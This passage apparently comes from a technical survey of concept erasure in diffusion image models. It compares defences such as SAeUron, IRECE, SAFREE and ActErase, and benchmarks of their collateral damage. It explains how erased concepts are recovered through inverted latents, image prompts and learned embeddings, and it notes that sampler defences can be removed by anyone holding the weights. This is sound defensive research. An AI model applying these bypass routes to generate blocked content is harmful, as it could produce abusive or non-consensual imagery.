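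Reconstruction error causes a further loss. SAeUron's autoencoders leave 18% of the variance unexplained for objects and 20% for styles. Discarding this remainder removes some information from every picture, while adding it back preserves any trace of the concept it contains. SAeUron's pseudocode seems to add it back, though the printed term has the wrong number of entries. Cassano and colleagues instead describe SAeUron as replacing the activation with the reconstruction alone.

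### An autoencoder that reads only text

In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) apply the autoencoder to the text encoder's residual stream, the vector for each token that one transformer block passes to the next. The autoencoder receives no input from the denoiser.

Interpret-then-Deactivate selects the most active features for the target concept, except those that are also among the most active for a list of concepts to keep. For example, "nudity" and "person" share features related to the human body, and these should stay. The method then scales down the selected features and decodes the result.

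Since even an unmodified reconstruction would slightly alter ordinary prompts, the method first decides whether to intervene. For a text vector e with reconstruction ê, it computes

‖e − ê‖²

If the reconstruction error is below a threshold, the method treats the target as present and passes on the edited vector. Otherwise it passes on e unchanged. The autoencoder thus acts as a classifier without separate training. In a test with 50 celebrities as targets, the errors for these targets were clearly separate from those for 100 other celebrities, 100 artistic styles and captions from COCO. Presumably the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct the targets especially well.

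Erasing a concept from the text embedding is enough to keep it out of the picture only if text is the only input. Tian and colleagues reason that the edit is enough because the text supplies most of the meaning, but an image prompt bypasses it, as it does HiRM. An inverted latent with an empty prompt also gives the classifier no concept name to detect. If the classifier passes the empty text on unchanged, the unconditional prediction ε_u is identical to the unerased model's.

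Learned embeddings do pass through the text encoder, but the threshold may help the attacker. An unusual vector is likely to have a large reconstruction error, and the method classifies prompts with large errors as harmless.

### Using features to audit erased models

Sparse autoencoders can also be used to test other erasure methods. Shi and colleagues took the concept directions they added to erased models from sparse autoencoders, and their audit works roughly like SAeUron in reverse. They audited Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasure with ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure. In the tested models, all of these methods except ESD-u change only cross-attention.

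The audit starts with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the concept, for example with a cat in one and a dog in the other. Shi and colleagues train the autoencoders only on the original model's activations, at the three places in the U-Net that respond most to the concept. They then use these autoencoders to encode both models' activations and measure each feature's contrast, which is the difference in its average value between the two prompts.

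The audit selects the ten features with the highest A(1 − R) at each place. A is the size of a feature's contrast in the original model divided by its standard deviation. R is the share of that contrast that survives erasure, limited to between 0 and 1. A feature whose contrast falls from 2.0 to 0.5 after erasure has R = 0.25, so its score is 0.75A.

During generation, the audit adds the original contrasts back:

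h′ = h + α σ (W_dec π)

Here h is the erased model's activation, π contains the original contrasts of the selected features, σ restores the scale of each channel, and α sets the strength. The addition happens at every position and step, but only in the conditional prediction, so the audit reveals little about ε_u.

At least one of the audit's two rules for choosing layers recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. Recovery succeeded in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted content, such as characters and logos. These figures are exploratory, because Shi and colleagues made some design choices after seeing test results. When they fixed the procedure in advance and tested UCE's erasure of cats on new images, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none for random features. The better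 rule had given 76% for the same combination in the exploratory tests. A small test on FLUX.1 [schnell] showed little difference, with the erased dog breed found in 11 of 48 images using the chosen features and 8 of 48 using random ones.

Feature activity predicts recovery only loosely. In almost every combination, directions built from features that erasure had weakened worked at least as well as directions built from features that had persisted. But in a controlled comparison on cats after UCE, features selected with SAeUron's score, which doesn't use the erased model, brought the cat back in 21 of 48 images, compared with 8 for features selected for their weakening. For artistic styles, adding the average difference between activations, without selecting any features, recovered the style in 37% of images, compared with 24% for the selected features.

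Measurements of how much features weaken are also unstable. The original and erased models normally produce different latents as they turn noise into an image, and this causes part of the difference in their activations. When Shi and colleagues gave both models identical latents, features still weakened, but mostly different ones. The two sets of top features overlapped by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop in a feature's activity after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the concept.

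### Images and latents as inputs

No published test appears to give a concept image, an inverted latent or an image prompt to a model protected by any of these methods. None of the twelve erasure methods in *TINA+* suppresses autoencoder features, and Shi and colleagues audited only methods that edit weights.

SAeUron is more promising than the text-encoder method because it works on the denoiser's activations. Cywiński and Deja recorded feature values during the unconditional prediction, when the network receives no concept name. A simple classifier could still identify the object at most denoising steps from only two features per class. Prompts had guided the generation of these pictures, but the features must have responded to the latent. Strengthening a style's features with an empty prompt also produced that style, so the features also influence ε_u.

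This may not be enough, because SAeUron edits only one block, and the U-Net's skip connections carry image detail from early layers past that block to later ones. Switching off the whole object block left objects visible even when they came from a prompt. A latent that already contains a photograph of a dog gives the other layers much more information about the dog than a prompt does.

With an image prompt, SAeUron's features could detect whatever the adapter has added up to the object block, but seven of the 16 layers where the adapter adds image features come after that block. This doesn't necessarily defeat the method, because text prompts also reach those later layers and SAeUron still removes many concepts from text-prompted images. However, an image prompt may convey a concept more strongly than the concept's name does, and Cywiński and Deja chose the features and multipliers using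 text-prompted images.

Anyone who has the weights can easily remove these modules, as with SPM and HiRM. Cywiński and Deja therefore consider SAeUron practical only where users have no direct access to the model. On a company's own servers, it adds about 2% to generation time.

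## Blocking the concept during sampling

A defence can also leave every weight unchanged and intervene while the model is generating the image. SAeUron edits the denoiser's activations, while IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure) edits the latent. Weng and colleagues released IRECE in December 2025 with M-ErasureBench, in which inverted latents made erased objects reappear in more than 90% of images.

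### How IRECE removes part of a latent

IRECE runs on top of a model from which another method has already erased the concept. Sampling begins as usual, from whatever latent the user supplies. At one chosen step, IRECE interrupts it:

1. It gives the current latent and the concept's name, such as "airplane", to the original, unerased model and records the cross-attention maps. These show how strongly each position in the image responds to the name.
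2. It enlarges the maps from different layers to a common size and adds them up.
3. It marks every position where the sum is at least 0.4.
4. It replaces the latent at the marked positions with fresh Gaussian noise.

With M for the mask (1 at marked positions, 0 elsewhere) and ξ for the noise, the last step is

z_t ← (1 − M) z_t + M ξ

The erased model then completes the remaining steps.

Weng and colleagues intervene at noise level 781 of 1,000, normally the eleventh of 50 sampling steps. At that level in Stable Diffusion 1.4, α_t is about 0.21 and σ_t about 0.98, so the latent is still mostly noise and a patch of pure noise has about the same strength as its surroundings.

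### Masking a small grid

Suppose one layer has a 2 × 2 map and another has a 4 × 4 map, and the picture shows an airplane right of centre. The coarse map has 0.30 in its top right quarter, 0.10 in its bottom right quarter and 0.05 in both left quarters. Enlarging it to 4 × 4 copies each value into four cells. Each cell below is the sum of the coarse and fine values, with sums of at least 0.4 in bold.

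| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.15 + 0.30 = **0.45** | 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38 |
| Row 2 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 | 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 | 0.35 + 0.30 = **0.65** | 0.20 + 0.30 = **0.50** |
| Row 3 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.32 + 0.10 = **0.42** | 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 |
| Row 4 | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |

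Four cells receive new random values. For example, a random draw of −0.4 would completely replace an old value of 1.1. The cell in the top right corner is just below the threshold and keeps its value, so part of a wing might survive. A threshold of 0.2 would mark six cells, and a threshold of 0.5 only two. The real latent has 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each.

### How much recovery remains

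The table shows the concept reproduction rate before and after adding IRECE. All the attacks use inverted latents of the ten CIFAR-10 objects.

| Access and prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, empty | 92.9% → 35.1% | 94.9% → 54.5% | 94.4% → 42.2% |
| White-box, "image" | 70.7% → 31.1% | 74.7% → 37.3% | 77.3% → 36.0% |
| White-box, "object" | 55.7% → 32.3% | 47.9% → 32.0% | 56.9% → 35.2% |
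| White-box, class name | 57.5% → 44.2% | 91.2% → 47.5% | 59.7% → 36.1% |
| Black-box, empty | 57.3% → 29.0% | 95.2% → 54.7% | 79.0% → 37.9% |
| Black-box, "image" | 40.7% → 23.4% | 58.9% → 33.4% | 44.8% → 25.9% |
| Black-box, "object" | 53.1% → 35.7% | 36.9% → 26.0% | 54.4% → 36.1% |
| Black-box, class name | 39.5% → 32.1% | 34.7% → 25.7% | 28.0% → 21.1% |

In the hardest setting (white-box, empty prompt), the rate fell by 57.8 percentage points for ESD (62% of its starting value), 52.2 for Receler (55%) and 40.5 for UCE (43%). Weng and colleagues summarise the reduction as "up to 40%", but 40 points is about the smallest of the three falls.

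With the class name and white-box access, Receler's figures for frogs, horses and ships are identical to UCE's both before and after IRECE, so they are probably a copying error.

The remaining rates are well above those for plain prompts, especially for UCE and Receler. They also vary greatly between objects. With ESD and an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate for trucks from 90.7% to 9.3%, but for automobiles only from 98.0% to 62.7%.

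This variation makes sense if IRECE is viewed as inpainting. After the replacement, the erased model has to fill a hole in the picture, and a car-shaped hole on a road suggests a car. A model that can still draw cars without a prompt may well draw another one. UCE leaves the unconditional prediction almost unchanged, which would explain why IRECE helps it least. Running IRECE on the unerased model would show how much the masking achieves by itself, but Weng and colleagues don't report this test.

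### Timing, threshold and image quality

If IRECE intervenes too early, the replacement disrupts the whole layout because the picture has little structure yet. If it intervenes too late, too few steps remain to blend in the new content, and traces of the concept survive. The mixing formula also suggests that near the end of sampling, when σ_t is about 0.14, the new noise would be seven times as strong as the noise the denoiser is trained to handle at that step.

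A low threshold removes related content along with the concept, while a high one leaves parts of the concept behind. Weng and colleagues show both effects in example images but do not measure them.

The evidence on image quality also consists of examples, in which the background stays much the same while the object either disappears (airplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks) or turns into something else (automobiles, cats, dogs, frogs and horses). The evidence includes no FID or CLIP scores and no tests on pictures without the concept. IRECE doesn't first check whether the concept is present, so it could damage a harmless picture in which some region responds strongly to the concept's name.

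IRECE as published intervenes only at a fixed step, noise level 781, so it would also fail to act on an image-to-image edit that starts at level 500 and never passes through 781. An operator could move the intervention to a later step, but would then face the problems of intervening late.

### What IRECE needs in order to find the concept

IRECE needs the concept's name and a model that still associates that name with the concept. In the main text, the attention maps always come from the original model, but in the supplement's algorithm, they come from the erased model in the white-box tests. For UCE with an empty prompt, the final rates were almost equal in the two settings (54.5% and 54.7%), so the source of the maps probably made little difference there. If the concept were erased more thoroughly, its name might no longer locate anything in the erased model's maps.

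The concept also needs to occupy a specific part of the picture. A truck or a face does, but Van Gogh's style covers the whole picture. Masking the style would mean replacing nearly the whole latent, so the model would generate a new picture instead of editing the one supplied.

Weng and colleagues tested IRECE only with inverted latents. It may work less well against an image prompt, because an adapter feeds in the concept's features at every step after the replacement. A learned embedding would do the same through the text layers.

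### Safeguards that depend on the prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard that also alters the latent features, but only if the prompt triggers it. The operator lists phrases for the unwanted concept, and their embeddings span a subspace of the text space. SAFREE then leaves out each word of the user's prompt in turn and measures how far the average embedding of the remaining words lies from that subspace. If this distance is more than 1% above the average distance for leaving out the other words, SAFREE treats the omitted word as pulling the prompt towards the concept and projects its embedding away from the subspace. By the published formula, it uses the altered prompt for the first five to nine steps.

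Latent re-attention, the part of SAFREE that acts on the latent features, compares the features that the original and altered prompts produce. A Fourier transform separates coarse patterns from fine ones, and SAFREE weakens the coarse components that are stronger with the altered prompt. If the two prompts are the same, so are their features, and this step changes nothing. It should therefore have no effect when sampling starts from an inverted latent with an empty prompt.

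Re-attention also contributes little against some text attacks. With the other parts in place, adding it lowered the success rate of P4D's adversarial prompts from 46.1% to 38.4%, but lowered the rate for MMA-Diffusion's prompts only from 59.8% to 58.5%. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports a similar rate of 60.1% for SAFREE against MMA-Diffusion. Its own method lowers the rate to 16.7% by choosing the kind and strength of intervention at each step based on the current state of the image.

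Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), the method from Kil and colleagues, resembles IRECE more closely. It uses cross-attention maps to mark regions, then steers them towards a safe alternative for the rest of the process. But it starts only when

cosine similarity of (ε_c − ε_u) and (ε_h − ε_u)

exceeds a threshold, where ε_h is the prediction for the harmful concept. With an empty prompt, ε_c − ε_u is zero and has no direction, so the condition cannot hold. For text prompts, EBSG copes well with several concepts at once. When Kil and colleagues blocked seven kinds of harmful content together instead of separately, the average share of acceptable images stayed at about 73%, while SAFREE's fell from 54.5% to 41.9%.

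Safeguards that rely on a concept's name can also become less effective once the name has been erased from the model. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) tested two such safeguards on models trained with DUO to avoid nudity. With DUO's β at 500, the share of images without detected nudity was 92.6% for DUO alone, 93.7% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 84.2% with SAFREE. Replacing the safeguards' written phrases with an embedding learned on the erased model raised the last two figures to 97.9% and 96.8%, respectively, but the images also differed more from the original model's.

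The written phrases did help where the erasure was weak. With β at 2,000, Safe Latent Diffusion raised DUO's success against violence from 18.7% to 58.0%. These results are a reason to take IRECE's maps from the original model. An operator who does not want to keep that model might be able to use a learned embedding instead.

### Safeguards that work without a prompt

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses no trigger. It compares pairs of harmless and concept prompts to select parts of the feed-forward networks, much as ConceptPrune does, but doesn't delete them. Instead, it stores the average activations from the harmless prompts and a mask of the places where the concept prompts score higher. During generation, it replaces the activations at those places with the stored averages at every step, for every prompt.

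On I2P prompts, ActErase reduced the number of exposed body parts from 665 to 6, while ConceptPrune reduced it to 33. FID improved slightly, from 17.0 to 16.7, but the CLIP score fell from 31.4 to 30.4. Across seven sets of mostly adversarial prompts, an average of 0.6% succeeded. However, the method is sensitive to its settings, and raising the mask threshold from 0.01 to 0.02 increased FID to 36.7. When Sun and colleagues erased several kinds of harmful content together, the model almost stopped drawing people.

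The replacement always runs, even when a user supplies a concept image or an inverted latent, but whether this blocks the concept in those cases is unknown. Sun and colleagues tested only text attacks. They also used prompts to choose the activations, so the mask could miss ones that matter when the concept comes from the latent.

Safe Denoiser (2025) responds to the latent. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the operator stores a set of unsafe images. At each step, the method estimates the finished picture those images would suggest for the current latent and subtracts it from the model's own estimate. The strength of the subtraction depends on how unsafe the latent appears. The method could detect a supplied picture without any prompt if the stored set contains something similar.

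| Method | What it changes | Trigger | Concept latent with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRECE | The latent in marked regions, once | A fixed step; the concept's name then sets the mask | Acts, and removes about half of recoveries |
| SAFREE | The prompt's embedding and latent features | Words close to the concept | Should do nothing |
| EBSG | The predicted noise in marked regions | A prompt that steers towards the concept | Cannot start |
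| ActErase | Activations in feed-forward networks | None, as it always runs | Acts, with unknown effect |
| Safe Denoiser | The estimate of the finished picture | Similarity to stored unsafe images | Should act if the stored images are similar |

### Protecting a service and protecting weights

All five defences are extra code in the program that runs the sampler. Anyone who runs that program can delete this code without training the model or having images of the concept. A developer who released IRECE with the weights would also need to release the unerased model that supplies its attention maps, and users could generate the concept with that model directly.

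For models with released weights, these defences offer no protection against a user who wants the concept, though they can still stop it from appearing by accident for users who leave them on. The erasure in the weights is the only protection left against users who turn them off. *BEM* (2026), which introduces an erasure method for flow-matching models, warns that an erased model should not be the only safeguard.

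On a hosted service, the operator controls the sampler and can apply the defence to every request while keeping the unerased model private. The extra computation is manageable. Yoon and colleagues measured 9.85 seconds per image with SAFREE and 6.78 with ESD. They did not measure IRECE, which came later, but it should need only about one extra pass through a second network and the memory to hold that network.

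The white-box results are relevant to an online photo editor even if its users never see the weights, because an editor that inverts uploaded pictures with its own erased model carries out the same computation as the white-box test. With IRECE and an empty prompt, the object would still appear in 35% to 54% of cases. That is too often for content the operator must never produce, so the service would also need to check uploads and finished images. On a service that accepts only text, IRECE would add little.

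## What erasure costs in generation and editing

An operator can switch off a safeguard in the sampler for harmless requests, but erasure that changes the denoiser's weights affects every request. A photo editor built on an erased denoiser uses the changed weights even when editing pictures of weddings or dogs.

Erasing a concept can damage the denoiser's ability to produce convincing pictures from a text prompt, draw things that resemble the erased concept, and give the right colours to the right objects. It can also damage editing, where the model has to reconstruct an inverted photograph faithfully, fill a masked area to match its surroundings, and follow a harmless image prompt. Nearly all published measurements of damage use only text prompts.

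### What FID and CLIP score miss

FID summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of features from an image-recognition network:

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^½)

FID does not use the prompts, so it would stay the same if a model swapped the pictures for two captions. CLIP score does use the prompts, but it averages over all of them. If 30 of 30,000 captions mention one related concept and the score for those captions falls from 26 to 16, the overall average falls by only 0.01.

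Both measures can also improve while the model loses related concepts. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used MACE to erase characters and other intellectual property from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Average FID improved from 13.20 to 12.99, but the share of related concepts the model could still generate fell from 57.8% to 38.3%.

Comparing an erased model's images with the original model's reveals more of the change than comparing them with real photographs, as ordinary FID does. Averaged over all the concepts in the benchmark, ordinary FID was 13.2 before erasure, 13.3 after MACE and 14.2 after ESD, where higher is worse. But the FID between the erased and original models' images was about the same for both methods, at 4.6 for MACE and 4.5 for ESD.

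### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

The benchmark covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, the styles of ten artists, ten items of intellectual property and three kinds of unsafe content. It has about 16,000 prompts per concept and tests seven methods on six criteria: concept removal together with image quality, agreement with prompts, damage to related concepts, performance on prompts in five other languages, resistance to adversarial prompts, and the computation required.

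Moon and colleagues measure damage to related concepts using the 100 dictionary words closest to the erased concept in CLIP's embedding space. They generate ten images for each word and count how many show what the word names. The table gives averages over the four categories. Concept Ablation maps the erased concept to an alternative, and Selective Amnesia adapts a technique from continual learning.

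| Method | Erased concept still appears | Adversarial prompts succeed | Related words drawn correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 49.1% | 59.2% | 13.2 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 25.2% | 53.5% | 13.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 28.0% | 52.8% | 14.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 19.6% | 50.2% | 16.6 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 10.7% | 31.6% | 15.2 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 15.3 |
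| ESD | 14.3% | 14.8% | 26.0% | 14.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 16.6% | 13.1% | 32.6 |

The three methods that remove the most also leave the model unable to draw about half of the related words correctly. Using FID to choose between ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion would be misleading, because ESD scores better but draws only about half as many related words correctly.

Erasing one concept can unexpectedly damage others. After erasing Pikachu, ESD produced a banana in two of ten images and Receler in one, compared with eight for the original model. MACE produced some bananas in the wrong colour, apparently because erasing the character also removed its yellow.

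The figures are approximate because the vision-language model used to detect characters and styles was right only about 83% of the time on labelled test sets. A higher score doesn't always mean a better model, either. The benchmark measures whether the other things in a prompt still appear when the erased concept is missing. Concept Ablation scored higher on this than the original model (60.1% against 56.4%), and Moon and colleagues suggest that leaving out one object makes the rest of the scene easier to draw.

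### Neighbours of the erased concept

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts that groups related concepts by the type of relation. Some look similar, such as cats and tigers, and some belong to the same family, such as goldfish and koi. Others are artists with similar styles or familiar pairs, such as the sun and the moon. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the related concepts that should have survived erasure.

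| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Erasure does the most damage to artist styles. Among related concepts such as goldfish and koi, Receler's rate also fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. UCE does well throughout, but it leaves the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of images, compared with 8.1% for Receler.

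Erasure can lower the quality of related pictures even when they remain recognisable. After UCE erased cats, the score for freedom from visible flaws in related pictures fell from 87.7 to 72.4, as measured by a model trained on human ratings. The flaws included misplaced body parts and cropped animals. Eleven participants who compared pairs of images also preferred the quality of the original model's images to UCE's.

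Amara and colleagues tried to protect the neighbours of an erased cat concept by adding animals such as tigers and panthers to the retention data one by one. The neighbours improved, but the model gradually regained the ability to generate cats.

A newer method partly avoids this conflict. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, define the model they want as the original one with its images reweighted:

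p_new(x | prompt) ∝ p_original(x | prompt) exp(−E(x))

The penalty E(x) is zero unless the image's CLIP similarity to the concept exceeds a threshold, so images below the threshold keep their relative probabilities. For Pikachu, adding related prompts to the training raised recognition of related concepts from 76% to 84%, and erasure stayed at 99%. Without the threshold, recognition of related concepts fell to 8%. The penalty depends on what the image shows, not on the prompt, which may be why the added prompts did not undo the erasure.

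George and colleagues also report accuracy on related and general concepts separately for ten earlier methods. For DUO, this shows a loss on related concepts that a single average would have mostly hidden. After DUO erased celebrities and fictional characters, the model drew 86% of general concepts correctly but only 46% of related ones. Its overall accuracy before erasure was 89%.

Another metric, FADE, compares the erased model with a reference model trained without the concept. It adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, so it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For styles, DUO had a better FID than UCE (9.0 against 14.8) but a much worse FADE (358 against 138). FADE isn't safe to use alone either, because one method with a very poor FID of 171 had a FADE of only 150.

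### Colours, counts and positions

Erasing nudity can also make a model worse at following prompts that have nothing to do with people. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". On average, scores fell by 41% for the relative position of objects, 29% for colours, 23% for counting and 10% for shapes.

FID was again a poor indicator of the damage. AdvUnlearn raised it only from 17.9 to 18.5, but cut the colour score by 52% and the counting score by 50%. With EAP, another erasure method, FID improved slightly while the position score fell from 0.117 to 0.070. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already bad at placing objects, so percentage drops in the position score exaggerate the practical loss.

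Erasure can avoid severe damage. A method called ACE removed nudity for 99.5% of 200 ordinary prompts without lowering the average composition score, although the position score fell by 31%. The nudity test did not include adversarial prompts.

The damage a method appears to do depends on how close the test prompts are to the erased concept. SPM kept its average composition score after erasing nudity. But when Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased everyday objects and their categories, SPM had the lowest accuracy of six methods on the concepts that should have survived. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 53%, compared with 67% for UCE. Their prompts included combinations such as "small red wooden car", and losses were greatest for the concepts closest to the erased one. They also found that attributes of an erased object moved to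 other things. For example, after couches were erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

### Protecting the unconditional prediction

The defences that best resist recovery through images may harm generation more than these averages suggest. Lu and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. Learned embeddings then recovered the concept in 0.6% of images. When the original model ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps, the erased model completed the concept in 3.2% of cases. But a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% after UCE, which resisted neither test well. After STEREO, it recognised them in 52.8%.

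Some of the conflict comes from the unconditional prediction ε_u. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) erased object classes and measured recognition of the remaining classes, which was 90.5% before erasure. Seven existing methods lowered it to between 72.6% and 84.5%. Adding a loss that keeps ε_u close to its original value helped six of the seven. For example, Concept Ablation improved from 75.7% to 82.9%, and UCE from 72.6% to 76.8%. The paper's own method, which uses the same loss, reached 87.8%.

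This protection takes little effort because it needs no list of concepts to keep, but a developer who wants to block recovery from inverted latents can't hold ε_u fixed everywhere. VisualErase instead protects ε_u only on the edited counterparts, which include few of the other things a user might edit.

### A test of harmless editing

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that evaluations increasingly cover near neighbours, combinations of concepts, paraphrases and changes of style. Harmless editing is still largely missing from them. None of the benchmarks above involves inverting a photograph, filling a mask or using an image prompt. Rusanovsky and colleagues did invert harmless photographs on erased models, but not to test for damage.

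A developer could fill much of this gap with a few hundred pictures:

| Ability | Input | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Inverted latents of harmless photographs, with an empty prompt | Difference between each photograph and its reconstruction |
| Inpainting | Photographs of the erased concept, with a harmless object beside it masked | Whether a suitable object fills the gap, and whether the border is visible |
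| Image prompts | Harmless pictures, supplied through a standard adapter | Similarity between the output and the supplied picture |
| Related concepts | Names of the ten nearest styles, people or objects | Share of images in which a classifier recognises them |
| Composition | Prompts with two objects in different colours | Share of images with both objects and both colours correct |

The developer should also run every test on the original model, with the same pictures, prompts and random seeds. For reconstruction, the developer should also pass each photograph through the encoder and decoder alone, since these lose some detail even without the denoiser. For image prompts, the developer should not score the results with the adapter's own encoder, which may miss the same details in the output that it missed in the prompt.

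Half the photographs should show subjects closely related to the erased concept. For nudity, these could include swimwear, classical sculpture and medical illustrations; for Van Gogh's style, paintings by Monet and Munch. The results for this half should go in a separate column because an average over all the photographs could hide the damage.

Small samples will miss moderate losses. If recognition falls from 80% to 70%, 50 images per model give a standard error of about nine percentage points for the difference, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 200 images per model, the standard error is about four points.

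### An invented example of the trade-off

All the numbers in this example are invented. A service receives a million editing requests a day. One hundred contain an erased concept, 20,000 contain something closely related, and the rest are unrelated.

Light erasure spoils 1% of related edits and 0.1% of unrelated ones, but the concept returns in 90% of requests that contain it. Deep erasure reduces that return rate to 5% but spoils 15% of related edits and 1% of unrelated ones. An upload filter catches 90% of pictures that show the concept, and wrongly refuses 5% of related pictures and 0.1% of unrelated ones.

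| Defence | Requests in which the concept returns | Harmless edits spoiled or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Light erasure | 90 | 1,180 |
| Light erasure and filter | 9 | 3,160 |
| Deep erasure | 5 | 12,800 |
| Deep erasure and filter | 0.5 | 14,780 |

(The totals ignore edits that the erasure would spoil and the filter would also refuse.)

Compared with light erasure alone, the filter loses about 24 harmless edits for each recovery it prevents, and deep erasure loses about 137. The filter therefore looks like the better choice unless users run the model themselves, in which case they can remove it and all 90 recoveries return. Deep erasure at least forces them to retrain the model or replace its weights.

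The deep erasure would also do well on a general quality test, since it leaves about 99% of harmless edits intact, but roughly one in seven edits to related pictures would go wrong.

### Why reconstruction and erasure conflict

If a model can invert any photograph and return it almost unchanged, it can do the same with a photograph of the erased concept, and a detector that recognises the concept in the original will nearly always recognise it in the copy. A low recovery rate in this test therefore requires the model to reconstruct some pictures badly, though a developer can hope to control which ones.

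The boundary will be hard to draw. Let R(x) be the model's reconstruction of a picture x. Suppose a is harmless and the model returns it exactly, so R(a) = a. A similar picture b shows the concept, and the model must move it at least a distance m away from the original. By the triangle inequality,

‖R(b) − R(a)‖ ≥ m − ‖b − a‖

If inputs a and b are 1 apart and m is 5, their reconstructions must be at least 4 apart, so a small difference between inputs has to produce a large difference between outputs. Networks usually change their output more gradually, so pictures near the boundary are likely to come out partly altered. A nude sculpture might be blurred in places, or a singer who resembles Taylor Swift might get a slightly different face.

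Rusanovsky and colleagues use a less demanding criterion, which only requires the latents that produce the concept to be improbable. Meeting it would protect people who generate pictures from random noise, but would not stop someone who supplies such a latent.

### Accepting the loss or filtering the input

In research on other image generators, the goal is to make reconstruction fail for chosen pictures. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, removed information about such pictures with negligible loss on those they wanted to keep. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes a test in which the generator VQ-GAN received only the central quarter of a picture and had to generate the rest. The output resembled random noise for pictures it was meant to forget, while quality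 declined only slightly for other pictures. These results show that selective loss is possible, but VQ-GAN is an older type of generator, and the tests do not show how well the approach would work for closely related concepts in a diffusion model.

The main argument for accepting the loss is that an edit can create something the user did not have. From one ordinary photograph, an editor might produce many new pictures of a person in scenes that never happened. Erasing the person's identity from the denoiser could prevent this even if someone removes the filters. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) adds that prompt filters are brittle when users reword their requests. These filters also do not inspect uploaded pictures.

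The opposing argument is that simply returning an uploaded picture gives the user nothing new. The encoder and decoder can do that without the denoiser, so changing the denoiser cannot completely prevent it. A filter can inspect the upload and the result, and the operator can adjust it without retraining the model or damaging other edits. The filter can also treat a request to remove a scratch from a picture differently from a request to undress the person in it. An erased denoiser has no direct way to distinguish these purposes when the prompt is empty.

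How far a developer goes to prevent recovery should depend on the concept as well as on who controls the model. Someone repairing a torn corner in a scanned Van Gogh poster has good reason to want the style reproduced exactly, and an editor that turned the poster into a realistic landscape would be useless to them. No edit needs to reconstruct sexual images of children faithfully, so a developer can accept considerable damage to related pictures to make recovery harder.
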